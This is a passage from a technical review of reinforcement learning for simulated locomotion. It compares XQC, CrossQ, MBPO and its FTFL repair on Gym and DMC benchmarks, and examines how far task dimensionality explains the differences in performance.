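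On those 55 tasks, XQC performed about as well on average as SimbaV2, the strongest competitor, with less than a quarter of the parameters and about a fifth of the arithmetic. It also processed 60% more frames per second when training on Gym Humanoid. When learning from camera images, it matched or beat DrQ-v2 on most tasks, with its largest lead on the humanoids. Because these results cover both Gym and the other suites, they are much better evidence of generality than the results on CrossQ's original six tasks, although all five groups of tasks simulate bodies in motion.

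Palenicek and colleagues also removed or replaced XQC's components one at a time on all 55 tasks, with five seeds each. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization caused the largest drop in performance, followed by returning to squared error. Removing weight normalization caused the smallest drop, although it had been the most important component in the improved CrossQ, so how much a component matters depends on the rest of the algorithm. Without weight normalization, XQC's weights grew and its effective learning rate fell toward zero, as the theory predicts. Changing the action repeat to one made no significant difference to XQC, which makes the mismatch in the earlier comparison with BRO less worrying.

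### Stored or current statistics

CrossQ's original explanation for the failure of batch normalization is that replayed and current actions have different statistics, which matters only if the critic takes the action as an input. Batch normalization had also failed on Atari, where the network receives only the screen and outputs one value for each button the agent can press. Mismatched action statistics can't explain that failure.

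Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that switching from stored to current statistics could reverse this failure. They tested C51, a successor to DQN with a replay buffer and a target network, on 26 Atari games with three seeds each. When the target network normalized with its stored averages, the area under C51's learning curve was 48% of what it was without normalization. When the target network used the current batch's statistics instead, the figure was 154%. The other settings stayed the same, so the change in statistics caused the improvement.

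In an intermediate version, performance rose steadily the more closely the stored averages followed the current batch. This supports the explanation that stored averages go out of date as the network changes and the agent reaches new parts of the game.

The team repeated the test with PQN, an algorithm that has neither a replay buffer nor a target network. PQN did poorly throughout 400 million frames of training when batch normalization used stored statistics. When it used current statistics, both to choose actions and to compute targets, PQN ended with a higher score than it did with layer normalization. The networks with batch normalization also tended to have fewer inactive units. The researchers report that this accompanies the better scores but do not claim that it causes them.

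The original explanation for why CrossQ's joint pass works was that it mixes replayed and current actions. The Atari results suggest that replacing stored averages with fresh ones also helps. The early Gym experiments changed both at once, so they can't show how much each contributes. An experiment on the same tasks could separate the two effects by keeping the stored averages but computing them from both kinds of action.

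## MBPO: generated data that helps on Gym and hurts on DMC

CrossQ's problems on DMC began in the critic, whereas MBPO leaves SAC's critic and policy unchanged and trains them mostly on data from a learned model instead of the simulator. On Gym's Ant, this let MBPO match SAC's performance with a tenth of the environment steps. On DMC, the same kind of data often slowed SAC's learning, and on several tasks the agent learned nothing.

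### How MBPO generates its data

MBPO is a "Dyna-style" algorithm, named after an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990. A Dyna-style agent learns to predict the results of its actions and then practices on its own predictions. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, combined this idea with SAC. With the settings that researchers later used to test MBPO on DMC, it works like this:

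1. The agent takes a step in the simulator and stores the real transition in its replay buffer.
2. The algorithm picks 400 stored states at random. In each one, the current policy chooses a new action, and the model predicts the next state and the reward. The 400 generated transitions go into a second buffer.
3. SAC makes 20 updates, each on a batch of 256 transitions, of which 95% are generated and 5% are real.
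4. Every 250 steps, the model trains again on the real transitions collected so far.

The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks, and a randomly chosen one makes each prediction. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number it predicts, with the variance representing uncertainty. The networks train on different random samples of the data, so their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce. Switching between networks makes it harder for the policy to exploit the mistakes of any one of them.

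A batch contains about 13 real transitions and 243 generated ones. With 20 updates per environment step, SAC therefore draws 256 real transitions per step, as many as ordinary SAC draws with one update. The other 4,864 draws are generated transitions, which estimate what the current policy's action would do in a stored state. The real buffer lacks this information because its transitions record the results of actions that older policies chose.

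Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on standard Gym tasks. On Ant, it did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO needed 14 minutes of simulated time on Hopper and 40 on Walker2d. To see whether MBPO's extra updates alone explained the gain, they ran SAC on Hopper with as many updates but no generated data. SAC learned only slightly faster than usual.

The original MBPO often predicted several steps ahead, with sequences that grew to 15 or 25 steps during training on some tasks. But on Hopper, single-step predictions kept much of the benefit. Janner and colleagues also derived a guarantee for sequences that start from a stored state and continue for *k* steps in the model:

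$$\eta[\pi]\ \ge\ \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]-\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi+k\,\epsilon_m\right)$$

Here η[π] is the policy's real expected return, η^branch is its return when the model supplies those *k* steps, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward. ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m measures the model's error on the current policy's actions. Adding one more model step lowers the first term in the parentheses by γ^k ε_π and raises the second by ε_m, so it improves the guarantee only if ε_m is less than γ^k ε_π. For the first step, where *k* is 0, the model's error must be smaller than the change in the policy.

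This is a worst-case bound, so it can't predict how well MBPO will do on a given task. But it shows that the case for generated data depends on an accurate model, and Janner and colleagues measured model accuracy only on Gym.

### The same settings on two suites

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and fifteen DMC tasks, with six seeds each and the same hyperparameters throughout. They limited the model to single-step predictions, so errors could not build up over a sequence. MBPO without its generated data is SAC, so the comparison isolates the effect of that data.

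The published settings give both SAC and MBPO 20 updates per step, but the discussion of the results describes SAC as making one. If SAC made only one, the two algorithms also differed in how often they updated.

On Gym, MBPO consistently learned faster than SAC and finished with higher returns. It also matched the original multi-step MBPO, so the new implementation was faithful and its shorter predictions did not hurt performance.

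On DMC, MBPO's results ranged from about as good as SAC's to complete failure. On six of the fifteen tasks, MBPO never did better than a random policy, while SAC began to learn right away. In a later paper, the researchers list seven such tasks: humanoid-stand, humanoid-walk, humanoid-run, quadruped-walk, quadruped-run, hopper-stand and hopper-hop. The failure in the Hopper case study therefore also occurs with two-legged and four-legged robots.

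ALM (Aligned Latent Models), the other model-based algorithm in that case study, showed the same pattern. Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Simplifying Model-based RL* to address a common weakness: learned models are trained to predict observations accurately, whether or not this helps the agent earn reward. ALM trains its compression of observations, its predictive model and its policy together on one objective, which is roughly the predicted reward minus the error in predicting the next compressed observation. The policy thus learns to earn reward while staying in states where the model is accurate.

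ALM does not need an ensemble. In Ghugare and colleagues' tests, its updates ran ten times as fast as MBPO's, and it reached near-optimal returns in about half the time SAC took. MBPO explores with SAC's random policy, whereas ALM builds on DDPG, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state and explores by adding noise to that action.

On DMC, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared ALM with a version whose policy learned only from real transitions. On six difficult tasks, that version learned well, while the full algorithm did no better than a random policy. MBPO and ALM differ in their base algorithm, exploration and model, so a quirk of SAC or a bug in one program is unlikely to explain both failures.

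### The cost of checking

MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, and many newer algorithms built on it. Yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that reported testing it on DMC, and only one of these, the Hopper case study, had noticed a gap. Part of the reason was cost. They assumed that the original code needs half a second per environment step, which is slightly faster than earlier measurements. Six tasks with six seeds and 500,000 steps per run would then take

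$$\frac{0.5\times 500{,}000\times 6\times 6}{3{,}600\times 24}\approx 104\ \text{GPU-days}$$

Their own JAX version took about 4 days on one NVIDIA RTX A5000 GPU. This 26-fold speedup made the rest of the investigation practical for a small group.

Computing time can't be the whole explanation, though. The 36 runs are independent and would take about three days each, so a laboratory with 36 GPUs could have finished them in less than a week. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also blame weak incentives, since researchers gain little by re-examining a method that is already widely cited. A 2020 reproducibility study of MBPO did not uncover the DMC failures.

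### Model error and a perfect model

The learned model was an obvious suspect. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its error as a percentage:

$$\frac{\lVert\hat y-y\rVert}{\lVert y\rVert}\times 100$$

Here *y* is the true next observation together with the reward, ŷ is the prediction, and the double bars denote length. On all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. On the DMC tasks where MBPO failed, it settled above 25%, and on the hopper tasks above 100%. A model that always predicted zero would score 100%, so by this measure the hopper model was less accurate than predicting zero. These errors are on transitions from the replay buffer, which the model had trained on.

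Returns on both hopper-stand and humanoid-stand fell as the share of generated data in each batch rose. On humanoid-stand, even a small amount reduced returns severely. Retuning the model in a sweep of 441 runs did not solve the problem.

A more informative test replaced MBPO's learned model with the simulator itself. A modified version of DMC could start from any stored state, run an action chosen by the current policy, and record the actual outcome. This gave MBPO 400 correct transitions for every environment step that counted toward its budget.

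This helped on tasks where MBPO had previously learned nothing. The test covered six DMC tasks, including some that MBPO had already learned with its own model. On four of the six, MBPO still did not consistently beat SAC's sample efficiency, though on Gym it had matched or beaten SAC even with an imperfect model. Prediction errors therefore explain why some runs never started to learn, but not all of MBPO's problems on DMC.

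Even with perfect predictions, MBPO's generated transitions start from states that older policies visited, so they only add new actions in those states. On DMC Hopper, for example, the hopper is on the ground in most early states, and trying 400 more actions there teaches the agent little about hopping. This may be one reason perfect data helped less than expected, though no experiment isolated this effect.

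### Critic values and loss of plasticity

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil next examined the critic. In most of the failed runs, MBPO's critic either gave values far below SAC's or predicted almost no return. On the quadruped tasks, it overestimated instead. The later paper describes underestimates on the order of −100 million. Returns in DMC cannot be negative, and even a reward of −1 at every step would give a value of only −100 with γ at 0.99. Wrong rewards can start such a decline, but values this extreme also require the critic's errors to feed back through its own targets.

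The underestimation was much milder with the perfect model, which suggests that the generated transitions were its main cause. Adding layer normalization to the critic also reduced it. MBPO still could not consistently beat SAC, so extreme values were not the only obstacle.

Loss of plasticity was another possible explanation, because MBPO updates its networks often and on changing data. But reinitializing the predictive model every 20,000 steps, or at longer intervals, made no visible difference. The researchers also found no significant overfitting in the model.

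Resetting the SAC part of MBPO, by giving it new policy and critic networks every 20,000 steps, had a larger effect. MBPO then learned both quadruped tasks and beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin. On humanoid-walk, it did better than a random policy but worse than SAC. It still learned nothing on the other tasks where it had failed. SAC with the same resets outperformed MBPO with resets. The resets repaired some damage to the networks, but agents with resets still usually did better without the generated data.

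### How the model lost the reward

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found a more specific cause. To study the model without a failing policy filling the buffer with poor data, they trained SAC on humanoid-stand, kept the buffer from its best run, and gradually fed those transitions to MBPO's model as if they were arriving during training. They did the same with Gym's Walker2d, where MBPO works.

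The humanoid buffer contained many rewards well above zero, but the model kept predicting rewards close to zero. The researchers traced this to its loss function. Each network predicts the next state and the reward together and minimizes a single sum, which for one transition is, up to constants,

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_j\left[\frac{(y_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}+\log\sigma_j^2\right]$$

The index *j* covers each part of the state and the reward. The correct value is *y*, and the predicted mean and variance are μ and σ². MBPO rescales the network's inputs to a standard range but not the targets *y*, so targets with large values can dominate the sum.

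Suppose the state has 20 parts, each of which typically changes by 5 per step, the reward is 0.8, and all the variances are 1. A network that always outputs zero has a squared error of 20 × 25 = 500 on the state and 0.64 on the reward. Learning the reward perfectly would reduce the total error by 0.64, while reducing the state error by 1% would reduce it by 5. Training therefore favors small improvements in the state predictions over learning the reward.

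With a Gym-like reward of 3, the reward error would start at 9 instead of 0.64, about 14 times as large. This helps explain how MBPO could succeed on Gym despite the same flaw. Dividing each target by its usual spread makes the reward count as much as any one part of the state, whatever the suite's reward scale.

The real loss also lets the network learn the variances. In principle, the network could give the reward a small variance, which would increase the weight of reward errors and offset the difference in scale. On humanoid-stand, any such correction was too weak to prevent the predicted rewards from collapsing.

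The earlier measure of model error could easily miss this collapse. If the true observation has a length of 20 and the model predicts it perfectly, but predicts a reward of 0 instead of 0.8, the error is only about 4%, even though the agent needs the reward to learn which actions are good.

The critic then learns from the wrong rewards. Suppose the humanoid earns 0.8 at every step, but the model predicts 0. With 95% generated data, the average reward in a batch is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. With γ at 0.99, this gives a value of about 4 instead of the correct 80. The critic assigns similar values to standing and lying on the ground, so the policy gets little training signal to stand up. The agent then collects fewer useful transitions for training the model.

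To test this explanation, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil normalized every target with its mean and spread in the replay buffer. The model's reward error fell almost to zero. When they ran the full algorithm with this change, the critic's values rose as the agent explored, and MBPO outperformed a random policy on humanoid-stand for the first time, though it still did worse than SAC. The experiment changed only the scaling of the targets, so it is strong evidence that the scale mismatch caused the collapse on this task.

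### Predicting the next state directly

MBPO's model predicts the change from the current state to the next, a common practice called residual prediction. If a joint moves from 1.00 to 1.02 radians, the model's target is 0.02. The change is usually easier to learn than the next state itself, because a network that outputs zero already predicts no movement, which is nearly right for slow systems.

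The model's predicted variance was much higher on humanoid-stand than on Walker2d, even after the researchers normalized the targets. The variance dropped sharply when they switched the target to the next state. They interpret the high variance as a sign that the model fitted the humanoid's movements poorly and produced unreliable transitions.

If the variances are in normalized units, as the procedure suggests, some of the drop in variance could come from the change of units rather than better predictions. Suppose a joint's position has a spread of 1 radian across the buffer, but its change per step has a spread of 0.1 radians. A prediction error of 0.05 radians is then 5% of the first spread and 50% of the second. The corresponding variances are 0.0025 and 0.25, a hundredfold difference for the same physical error.

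The agent's returns are not affected by this problem, and they also favored the new target. On humanoid-stand, predicting the next state with normalized targets produced much better policies than normalization alone. The researchers then tried all four combinations on the seven DMC tasks where MBPO had failed, with three seeds each:

| Model predicts | Targets as they are | Normalized targets |
|---|---|---|
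| Change in state | No better than random (original MBPO) | Modest improvement, low returns |
| Next state | Close to random | Strong, stable returns on five of seven tasks |

Neither change was enough alone. Without normalization, the reward still counts for little in the loss. If the model uses normalization but still predicts residuals, its rewards are accurate, but the states it generates apparently remain too unreliable.

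It is less clear why residual prediction works on Gym but not on DMC. DMC's longer time steps might matter, because the body moves further between states, which makes "nothing moves" a worse starting guess. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suggest that residual prediction can amplify small errors in unstable systems. Their experiments don't directly test either explanation.

### Results of the repair

In the main comparison, with six seeds, the repaired algorithm, Fixing That Free Lunch (FTFL), beat SAC on all three humanoid tasks and both quadruped tasks in DMC. It also matched MBPO's strong results on all six Gym tasks.

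Widening the model's layers from 200 to 400 units improved some scores further. The larger model did better on the quadruped tasks according to the main text, but only on the humanoid tasks according to the appendix.

FTFL's lead over SAC on the quadrupeds may be partly due to a weak baseline. The sequel lists 20 updates per step for SAC as well, although nine were enough to make it fail on quadruped-run in the primacy bias experiments. SAC with periodic resets would be a stronger baseline, since it beat MBPO with resets in the first paper, but the sequel does not compare FTFL with it.

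In a 2026 revision, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods derived from MBPO and designed to avoid bad generated data. M2AC keeps the half of the generated transitions on which the ensemble agrees most, and lowers their rewards in proportion to the remaining disagreement. MACURA discards every transition whose disagreement exceeds a set limit, even if none remain. Both methods failed on humanoid-stand with MBPO's usual model but learned with the repaired one.

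This result makes sense if the networks share the same flaw. When all seven predict a reward near zero, a filter based on disagreement has no basis for rejecting their predictions, and M2AC's penalty can only lower the rewards further. The test covers just one task, and the researchers did not tune either algorithm extensively, but it shows that screening the data cannot always replace fixing the model.

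### The two Hopper failures

FTFL still fell short of SAC on hopper-stand and hopper-hop, although its predicted rewards no longer collapsed and its variance was lower. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspected that the cause was the touch sensors in DMC Hopper's foot, whose readings jump when the foot lands.

The model represents each prediction as a bell curve with one peak, which suits smooth changes but not jumps. Suppose a touch sensor reads 0 in the air and 10 on the ground, and the model cannot predict whether the foot will land during the next step. If both outcomes are equally likely, the best-fitting bell curve has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so its most likely prediction is a half-contact that never occurs. The model also draws the sensor reading and the foot's position independently, so a generated state may combine a foot in the air with a strong touch signal.

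The researchers removed the touch readings from the observations and reran both algorithms with six seeds. FTFL then matched SAC on hopper-stand, but not on hopper-hop. The touch readings were therefore an obstacle on hopper-stand, but removing them is not a general solution, because the agent may need them on other tasks. A model that can represent several distinct outcomes would be a more natural remedy.

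The perfect-model experiment complicates this explanation, because MBPO still did worse than SAC on hopper when the simulator supplied exact predictions, including the touch readings. Removing the sensor also changes the inputs to the policy and critic, so part of the benefit on hopper-stand may come from that change instead of from better predictions.

Nobody has explained the remaining failure on hopper-hop, but poor exploration is a plausible cause. The task gives no reward until the robot is upright and moving, and the agent can't learn much from a model about rewards that are almost absent from the model's training data. The improved CrossQ, which uses no learned model, also did poorly there.

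### Whether the gap was fundamental

In their first paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil asked whether the gap between Gym and DMC was fundamental or could be fixed with modern techniques. They answered, "yes they are fundamental, and no we cannot." Their follow-up paper showed that this was too strong, because two small changes to the model's targets turned five complete failures into wins over SAC. Most of the remedies in the first paper dealt with the critic, the policy, or the model's size and training schedule, and none rescaled the targets.

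The first paper's experiments correctly identified generated data as the source of the failures and showed that removing it was usually better than treating the symptoms. But many failed attempts at a repair are weak evidence that none exists, especially when they all leave the same part of the algorithm unchanged.

The sequel's DMC results cover only the seven tasks on which MBPO had failed completely, so they don't show whether FTFL beats SAC on the other eight, including those on which MBPO learned more slowly than SAC. The perfect-model results suggest that accurate predictions may not be enough for all of these eight tasks. Neither paper includes MyoSuite, and the sequel does not try to repair ALM, which may fail for a different reason because it predicts rewards separately.

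Even the first paper noted one strong counterexample, DreamerV3, which had state-of-the-art sample efficiency on DMC. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) applied DreamerV3 to more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Minecraft, with one set of hyperparameters. DreamerV3 relies on generated data even more than MBPO does, because its policy learns only from sequences that its model generates, each up to 16 steps long.

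Several parts of DreamerV3's design protect it from the problems that FTFL repairs. It has a separate output network for the reward, and it predicts the next compressed state directly instead of the change. It also reduces differences in scale with a function called symlog:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

This turns 0.8 into about 0.59 and 100 into about 4.6, so a 125-fold difference shrinks to about 8-fold. DreamerV3 also treats reward prediction as classification, much as XQC's critic does for values, so the size of the reward does not determine the size of the gradient, and a reward of 0.8 can produce as strong a learning signal as a reward of 100.

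Hafner and colleagues designed these features so that one configuration would work across very different tasks, which MBPO's original Gym tests did not require. Later work also supports careful reward prediction. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) introduced Simulus, an agent that predicts rewards and returns by classification, and found that this improved its sample efficiency in tests that included DMC.

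An algorithm can benefit from a learned model without relying on it for 95% of its training data. Generated data plays a smaller role in *MAD-TD* (2024), where it helps train the critic and stabilize learning at eight updates per step, with the same hyperparameters on all of DMC's humanoid and dog tasks. Even when the critic uses no generated data, learning to predict the environment improves the features the agent uses to make decisions.

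## How far dimensionality explains the gaps

Dimensionality is a poor predictor of which algorithm will fail on which suite, although a common explanation for why CrossQ, MBPO and similar algorithms fail outside Gym is that the new tasks are bigger. A task's dimensionality is how many numbers the agent receives in each observation and how many it must choose for each action. MBPO failed on DMC's small Hopper and succeeded on Gym's much larger Humanoid. High-dimensional tasks can still be harder to learn, and SAC does worst on DMC's largest bodies.

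### Task sizes

| Task | Observations | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gym Hopper | 11 | 3 |
| Gym Walker2d | 17 | 6 |
| Gym Humanoid, version 4 | 376 | 17 |
| Gym Humanoid, version 5 | 348 | 17 |
| DMC Acrobot | 6 | 1 |
| DMC Hopper | 15 | 4 |
| DMC Walker | 24 | 6 |
| DMC Humanoid | 67 | 21 |
| DMC Dog | 223 | 38 |
| MyoSuite hand, ten tasks | 83 to 115 | 39 |
| HumanoidBench, 14 tasks | 51 to 77 | 19 |
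| MetaWorld | 39 | 4 |

The HumanoidBench sizes come from *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a model-based algorithm. *WIMLE* lists 24 action dimensions for DMC's Humanoid, as do Nauman and colleagues, but DMC's technical report lists 21.

The size of an observation depends partly on how the designers describe the body. Version 5 of Gym's Humanoid dropped 28 values that were always zero, which didn't make the task meaningfully easier. Most of the remaining 348 values describe the inertia, velocity and forces of individual body parts, and much of this follows from 45 joint positions and velocities. Janner and colleagues' original code for MBPO used only those 45. DMC describes a similar body with 67 numbers.

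### How extra dimensions can hurt

With more motors to control, the agent's experience covers a smaller share of the possible combinations of commands. Suppose each motor command ranges from −1 to 1, and a random action counts as close to a chosen one if every command is within 0.5 of the corresponding command in the chosen action. If the chosen commands are all in the middle of the range, each random command has a one-in-two chance of being close. With Gym Hopper's three motors, about 125,000 of a million random actions are close to the chosen one. With the Dog's 38 motors, the chance is about one in 275 billion, so a million steps will almost certainly include none. This overstates the problem, because a network can learn what an ankle torque does without trying it with every possible combination of the other torques. But the critic still has to estimate values for many more unfamiliar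 actions.

Those estimates matter because the policy moves toward actions the critic rates highly, and more commands give it more ways to exploit the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic's error rises or falls by 1 for each unit of change in any one command. With *d* commands, moving one unit in the direction where the error rises fastest adds √*d* to the estimate without improving the action's true value. The added error is 2 for DMC Hopper and about 6 for the Dog.

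SAC's entropy bonus also grows with the number of action dimensions. At the usual starting temperature of 1, a uniformly random action earns a bonus of about 26 on the Dog, compared with 2.8 on DMC Hopper. The reward in both tasks is at most 1 per step, so the critic's targets on the Dog are mostly entropy bonus until SAC lowers the temperature.

More inputs can also produce larger gradients. The size of the gradient for a layer's weights is proportional to the length of the layer's input vector, which grows with the square root of the number of inputs if they all have a similar spread. The critic receives 19 observation and action values on DMC Hopper and 261 on the Dog. For the same error signal from the later layers, its first-layer gradient would be about 3.7 times as large on the Dog, which is far less than the increase that can occur when training goes wrong.

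### Three critics on the Dog

Nauman and colleagues compared three critic architectures on the Dog tasks, keeping the rest of the BRO algorithm the same: BRO's own critic, which uses layer normalization; an earlier residual network with spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input; and a plain network with no normalization.

| Critic | Final return | Gradient norm | Mean value | Error against targets |
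|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's own | 763.5 | 35.5 | 58.06 | 0.38 |
| Spectral | 73.5 | 88 | 153.85 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 96,100 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

All the columns except final return are averages over training. BRO's critic gave plausible values on average, while the plain critic's average was more than a thousand times DMC's maximum of about 100. The plain critic's gradients were about 2,700 times as large as BRO's, even though both critics received the same inputs. Differences in size alone could not produce such a gap, so the plain critic's errors must have fed back through its own targets.

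The spectral critic had the lowest return, even though its gradients and values were much closer to normal than the plain critic's. Nauman and colleagues conclude that a single cause of these failures is difficult to identify.

BRO's architecture also did best on the other tasks in this comparison, but its lead was largest on the Dogs. A simpler network of five layers, each followed by layer normalization, did about as well on average, and BRO's residual connections made a difference mainly on complex tasks such as the Dogs. High dimensionality may therefore make a poorly designed critic more likely to fail, but an agent with the right critic still learned well with the same 223 observation dimensions and 38 action dimensions.

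### Regularization and overestimation

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), also found that normalization was crucial on the Dogs. The researchers added different combinations of regularization methods to SAC and tested 64 designs on seven DMC tasks and seven MetaWorld tasks, with 2 or 16 updates per step and ten seeds for each combination.

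Layer normalization was essential on the study's two Dog tasks, dog-run and dog-trot. At 16 updates per step, combining it with periodic resets worked best. After 4 million training steps, the strongest designs came close to a model-based agent that had previously been well ahead. Once an agent had layer normalization and resets, the choice of method for limiting overestimation made little difference. Layer and spectral normalization reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose.

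The researchers then measured how strongly various signs of training problems correlated with the agents' returns. Across all of DMC and MetaWorld, overestimation had the strongest correlation with low returns. Overestimation was highest on the Dog tasks, but the size of the critic's gradients was a better predictor there. The researchers suggest that overestimation predicts returns well only after more basic problems, such as loss of plasticity, are resolved. These correlations combine runs with different regularization methods, so they do not establish what caused the failures.

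The gradient problem does not require a large action space. MetaWorld tasks have only 39-dimensional observations and four-dimensional actions, yet large gradients accompanied low returns there, as they did on the DMC Dog tasks. On the other DMC tasks, larger gradients tended to accompany higher returns.

The best remedy also differed between the suites. Layer normalization did very poorly on MetaWorld, and spectral normalization worked better there. Using the lower of two critics' estimates helped on DMC's locomotion tasks but hurt on MetaWorld. It also hurt on hopper-hop, one of DMC's smaller locomotion tasks, even when the agent had other regularization. A rule such as "use more regularization on bigger tasks" would not explain most of these differences.

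### Small tasks that fail and large ones that succeed

Dimensionality does not explain MBPO's failures, because MBPO did not do best on the smallest bodies. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that its relative prediction error was above 100% on DMC's hopper tasks and lower on DMC's much larger humanoid. MBPO learned well on Gym's Humanoid, which has at least three times as many observation dimensions and more than four times as many action dimensions as DMC's hopper. ALM learned Gym's walker but not DMC's, although both have six motors.

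A task with few dimensions can still be hard. DMC's Acrobot is a two-link pendulum with six observations and a single motor at the joint between the links. Nauman and colleagues found that BRO could reliably solve dog-walk and dog-trot within a million steps, but could not reliably swing the Acrobot upright in that time. Part of the difficulty is that the agent must control both links with one motor. Adding a motor at the other joint would increase the dimensionality but probably make the task easier.

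MyoSuite provides another comparison, because its simulated hand has 39 actions, one more than the Dog. Aghabozorgi and colleagues list the following IQM scores after a million steps:

| Algorithm | MyoSuite | DMC Dog and Humanoid | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.714 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.466 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| SimbaV2 | 0.990 | 0.808 | 0.799 |

These scores use different scales. On MyoSuite, 0.714 means the agent reached the goal in about 71% of attempts. On DMC, 0.069 means a return of 69 out of 1,000, and an agent can earn partial reward without ever performing the task properly. HumanoidBench scores compare the agent's return with those of a random policy and a successful one. The difference between 0.714 and 0.069 therefore does not mean that the Dog and Humanoid tasks are ten times as hard as MyoSuite.

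Comparing SAC with SimbaV2 on the same tasks reduces this problem. SAC's score is 72% of SimbaV2's on MyoSuite, 21% on HumanoidBench and 9% on the Dog and Humanoid tasks. Dimensionality does not explain why SAC does relatively better on MyoSuite than on HumanoidBench, since MyoSuite tasks have more action dimensions (39 compared with 19) and every MyoSuite task has more observation dimensions than any of the HumanoidBench tasks.

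Other published averages support this comparison, although SAC's exact score on MyoSuite is uncertain. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SimbaV2, reports ordinary means for SAC of 0.607 on MyoSuite and 0.136 on the Dog and Humanoid tasks. Goh and colleagues quote a lower SAC score on MyoSuite from the developers of TD-MPC2, 38% with a wide confidence interval.

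Some of this evidence favors dimensionality. Lee and colleagues report a mean score of 0.762 for plain SAC on 21 easier DMC tasks, far above its score on the Dogs and Humanoids, which have the largest bodies in DMC. But those bodies are also difficult to balance, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of instability.

### Balance, reward and contact

The number of joints that must be in acceptable positions at the same time may matter more than the total number of actions. One badly controlled joint may make a dog or humanoid fall, whereas the MyoSuite hand can drop a pen but cannot fall over. If each joint independently has a 90% chance of being in an acceptable position, four joints will all be acceptable 66% of the time, and 21 joints only 11% of the time.

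Reward and episode rules can matter more than dimensionality. DMC's small Hopper can be harder to learn to control than Gym's larger Humanoid, because Hopper gets no reward while on the ground, whereas Humanoid starts upright and is reset after a fall.

Contact makes it harder to predict what the body will do next. A learned model with a single-peaked prediction may average two distinct outcomes, as MBPO's model can when the hopper's foot might or might not land. Aghabozorgi and colleagues designed their algorithm, WIMLE, to avoid this. Its model receives random numbers along with the state and action, so it can produce different predictions. For each real transition, training generates four predictions and corrects only the one closest to what happened. One prediction can then represent a landing and another a foot still in the air.

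On humanoid-run, WIMLE did significantly better than an otherwise identical version that used a single-peaked model like MBPO's. The body, observations and actions were the same in both versions, so the improvement came from how the model represented the possible outcomes. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of contact, because predicting several outcomes may also help with other complicated movements.

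WIMLE is also strong evidence that generated data can work on large DMC bodies. It reached an IQM of 0.897 on the Dog and Humanoid tasks, compared with 0.864 for BRO. It did nearly as well in another test in which the policy and critic learned only from generated transitions. WIMLE gives less weight to transitions on which its predictions disagree and starts from a stronger version of SAC than MBPO does. The researchers also chose the number of steps the model predicts for each task separately, so the results do not come from one fixed configuration.

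### Redundant muscles

Muscles add actions without necessarily adding new movements. Several muscles may pull the same joint, so different combinations of signals can produce the same torque. This redundancy affects exploration differently than extra joints do.

Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues (2022), in *DEP-RL*, consider one joint whose motor is replaced by *n* smaller motors, each with 1/*n* of its strength. If every motor receives random commands, and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the total force is

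$$\operatorname{Var}(F)=\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right]$$

Here σ² is the variance the original motor would produce with the same kind of random command. If the commands are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/*n*. Fifty small motors then produce typical random forces only 14% as large as the original motor's, because their commands mostly cancel. If ρ is 0.5, the forces are 71% as large. The joint's strength and range of movement are the same in every case, so the extra actions weaken exploration only because the agent varies them independently.

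Schumacher and colleagues therefore explored with coordinated muscle signals. Their method, differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), adjusts the connections between muscle-length sensors and muscle signals according to which lengths change together. This quickly produces large, coordinated movements. During training, DEP takes control for short periods within an episode, and the learned policy controls the body the rest of the time.

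With this method, the researchers trained an arm with seven joints and 50 muscles to reach for targets, and a simulated ostrich with 120 muscles to run. The method was more sample-efficient than existing approaches on all the tasks they considered, even though they did not reduce the number of actions or group the muscles by hand. Much of the difficulty of these large action spaces therefore came from how earlier agents explored them.

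Redundancy may also make some tasks easier once the agent has found useful movements, because many combinations of muscle signals can produce the same movement. This could help explain why SAC does fairly well on MyoSuite despite its 39 actions. Nobody has tested this explanation on the ten standard tasks, and their fixed base and rewards for partial progress may matter more.

### Isolating the effect of dimensionality

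Within a single suite, plain SAC tends to do worse on the largest bodies, and the choice of critic makes a bigger difference there, so high dimensionality is most useful as a sign that the critic may be limiting performance. Across suites, the number of observation and action dimensions does not reliably predict which tasks will be hard or whether an algorithm's lead will carry over.

A direct test would change the number of dimensions while keeping the body and task the same. Schumacher and colleagues did part of this by adding redundant actuators to a two-joint arm to see how well different kinds of random commands explored its positions. They found that common exploration methods were inadequate with many redundant actuators.

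The same idea could test the gap between Gym and DMC. Researchers could start with Gym Hopper, where SAC and MBPO both work, and add observations and actions separately:

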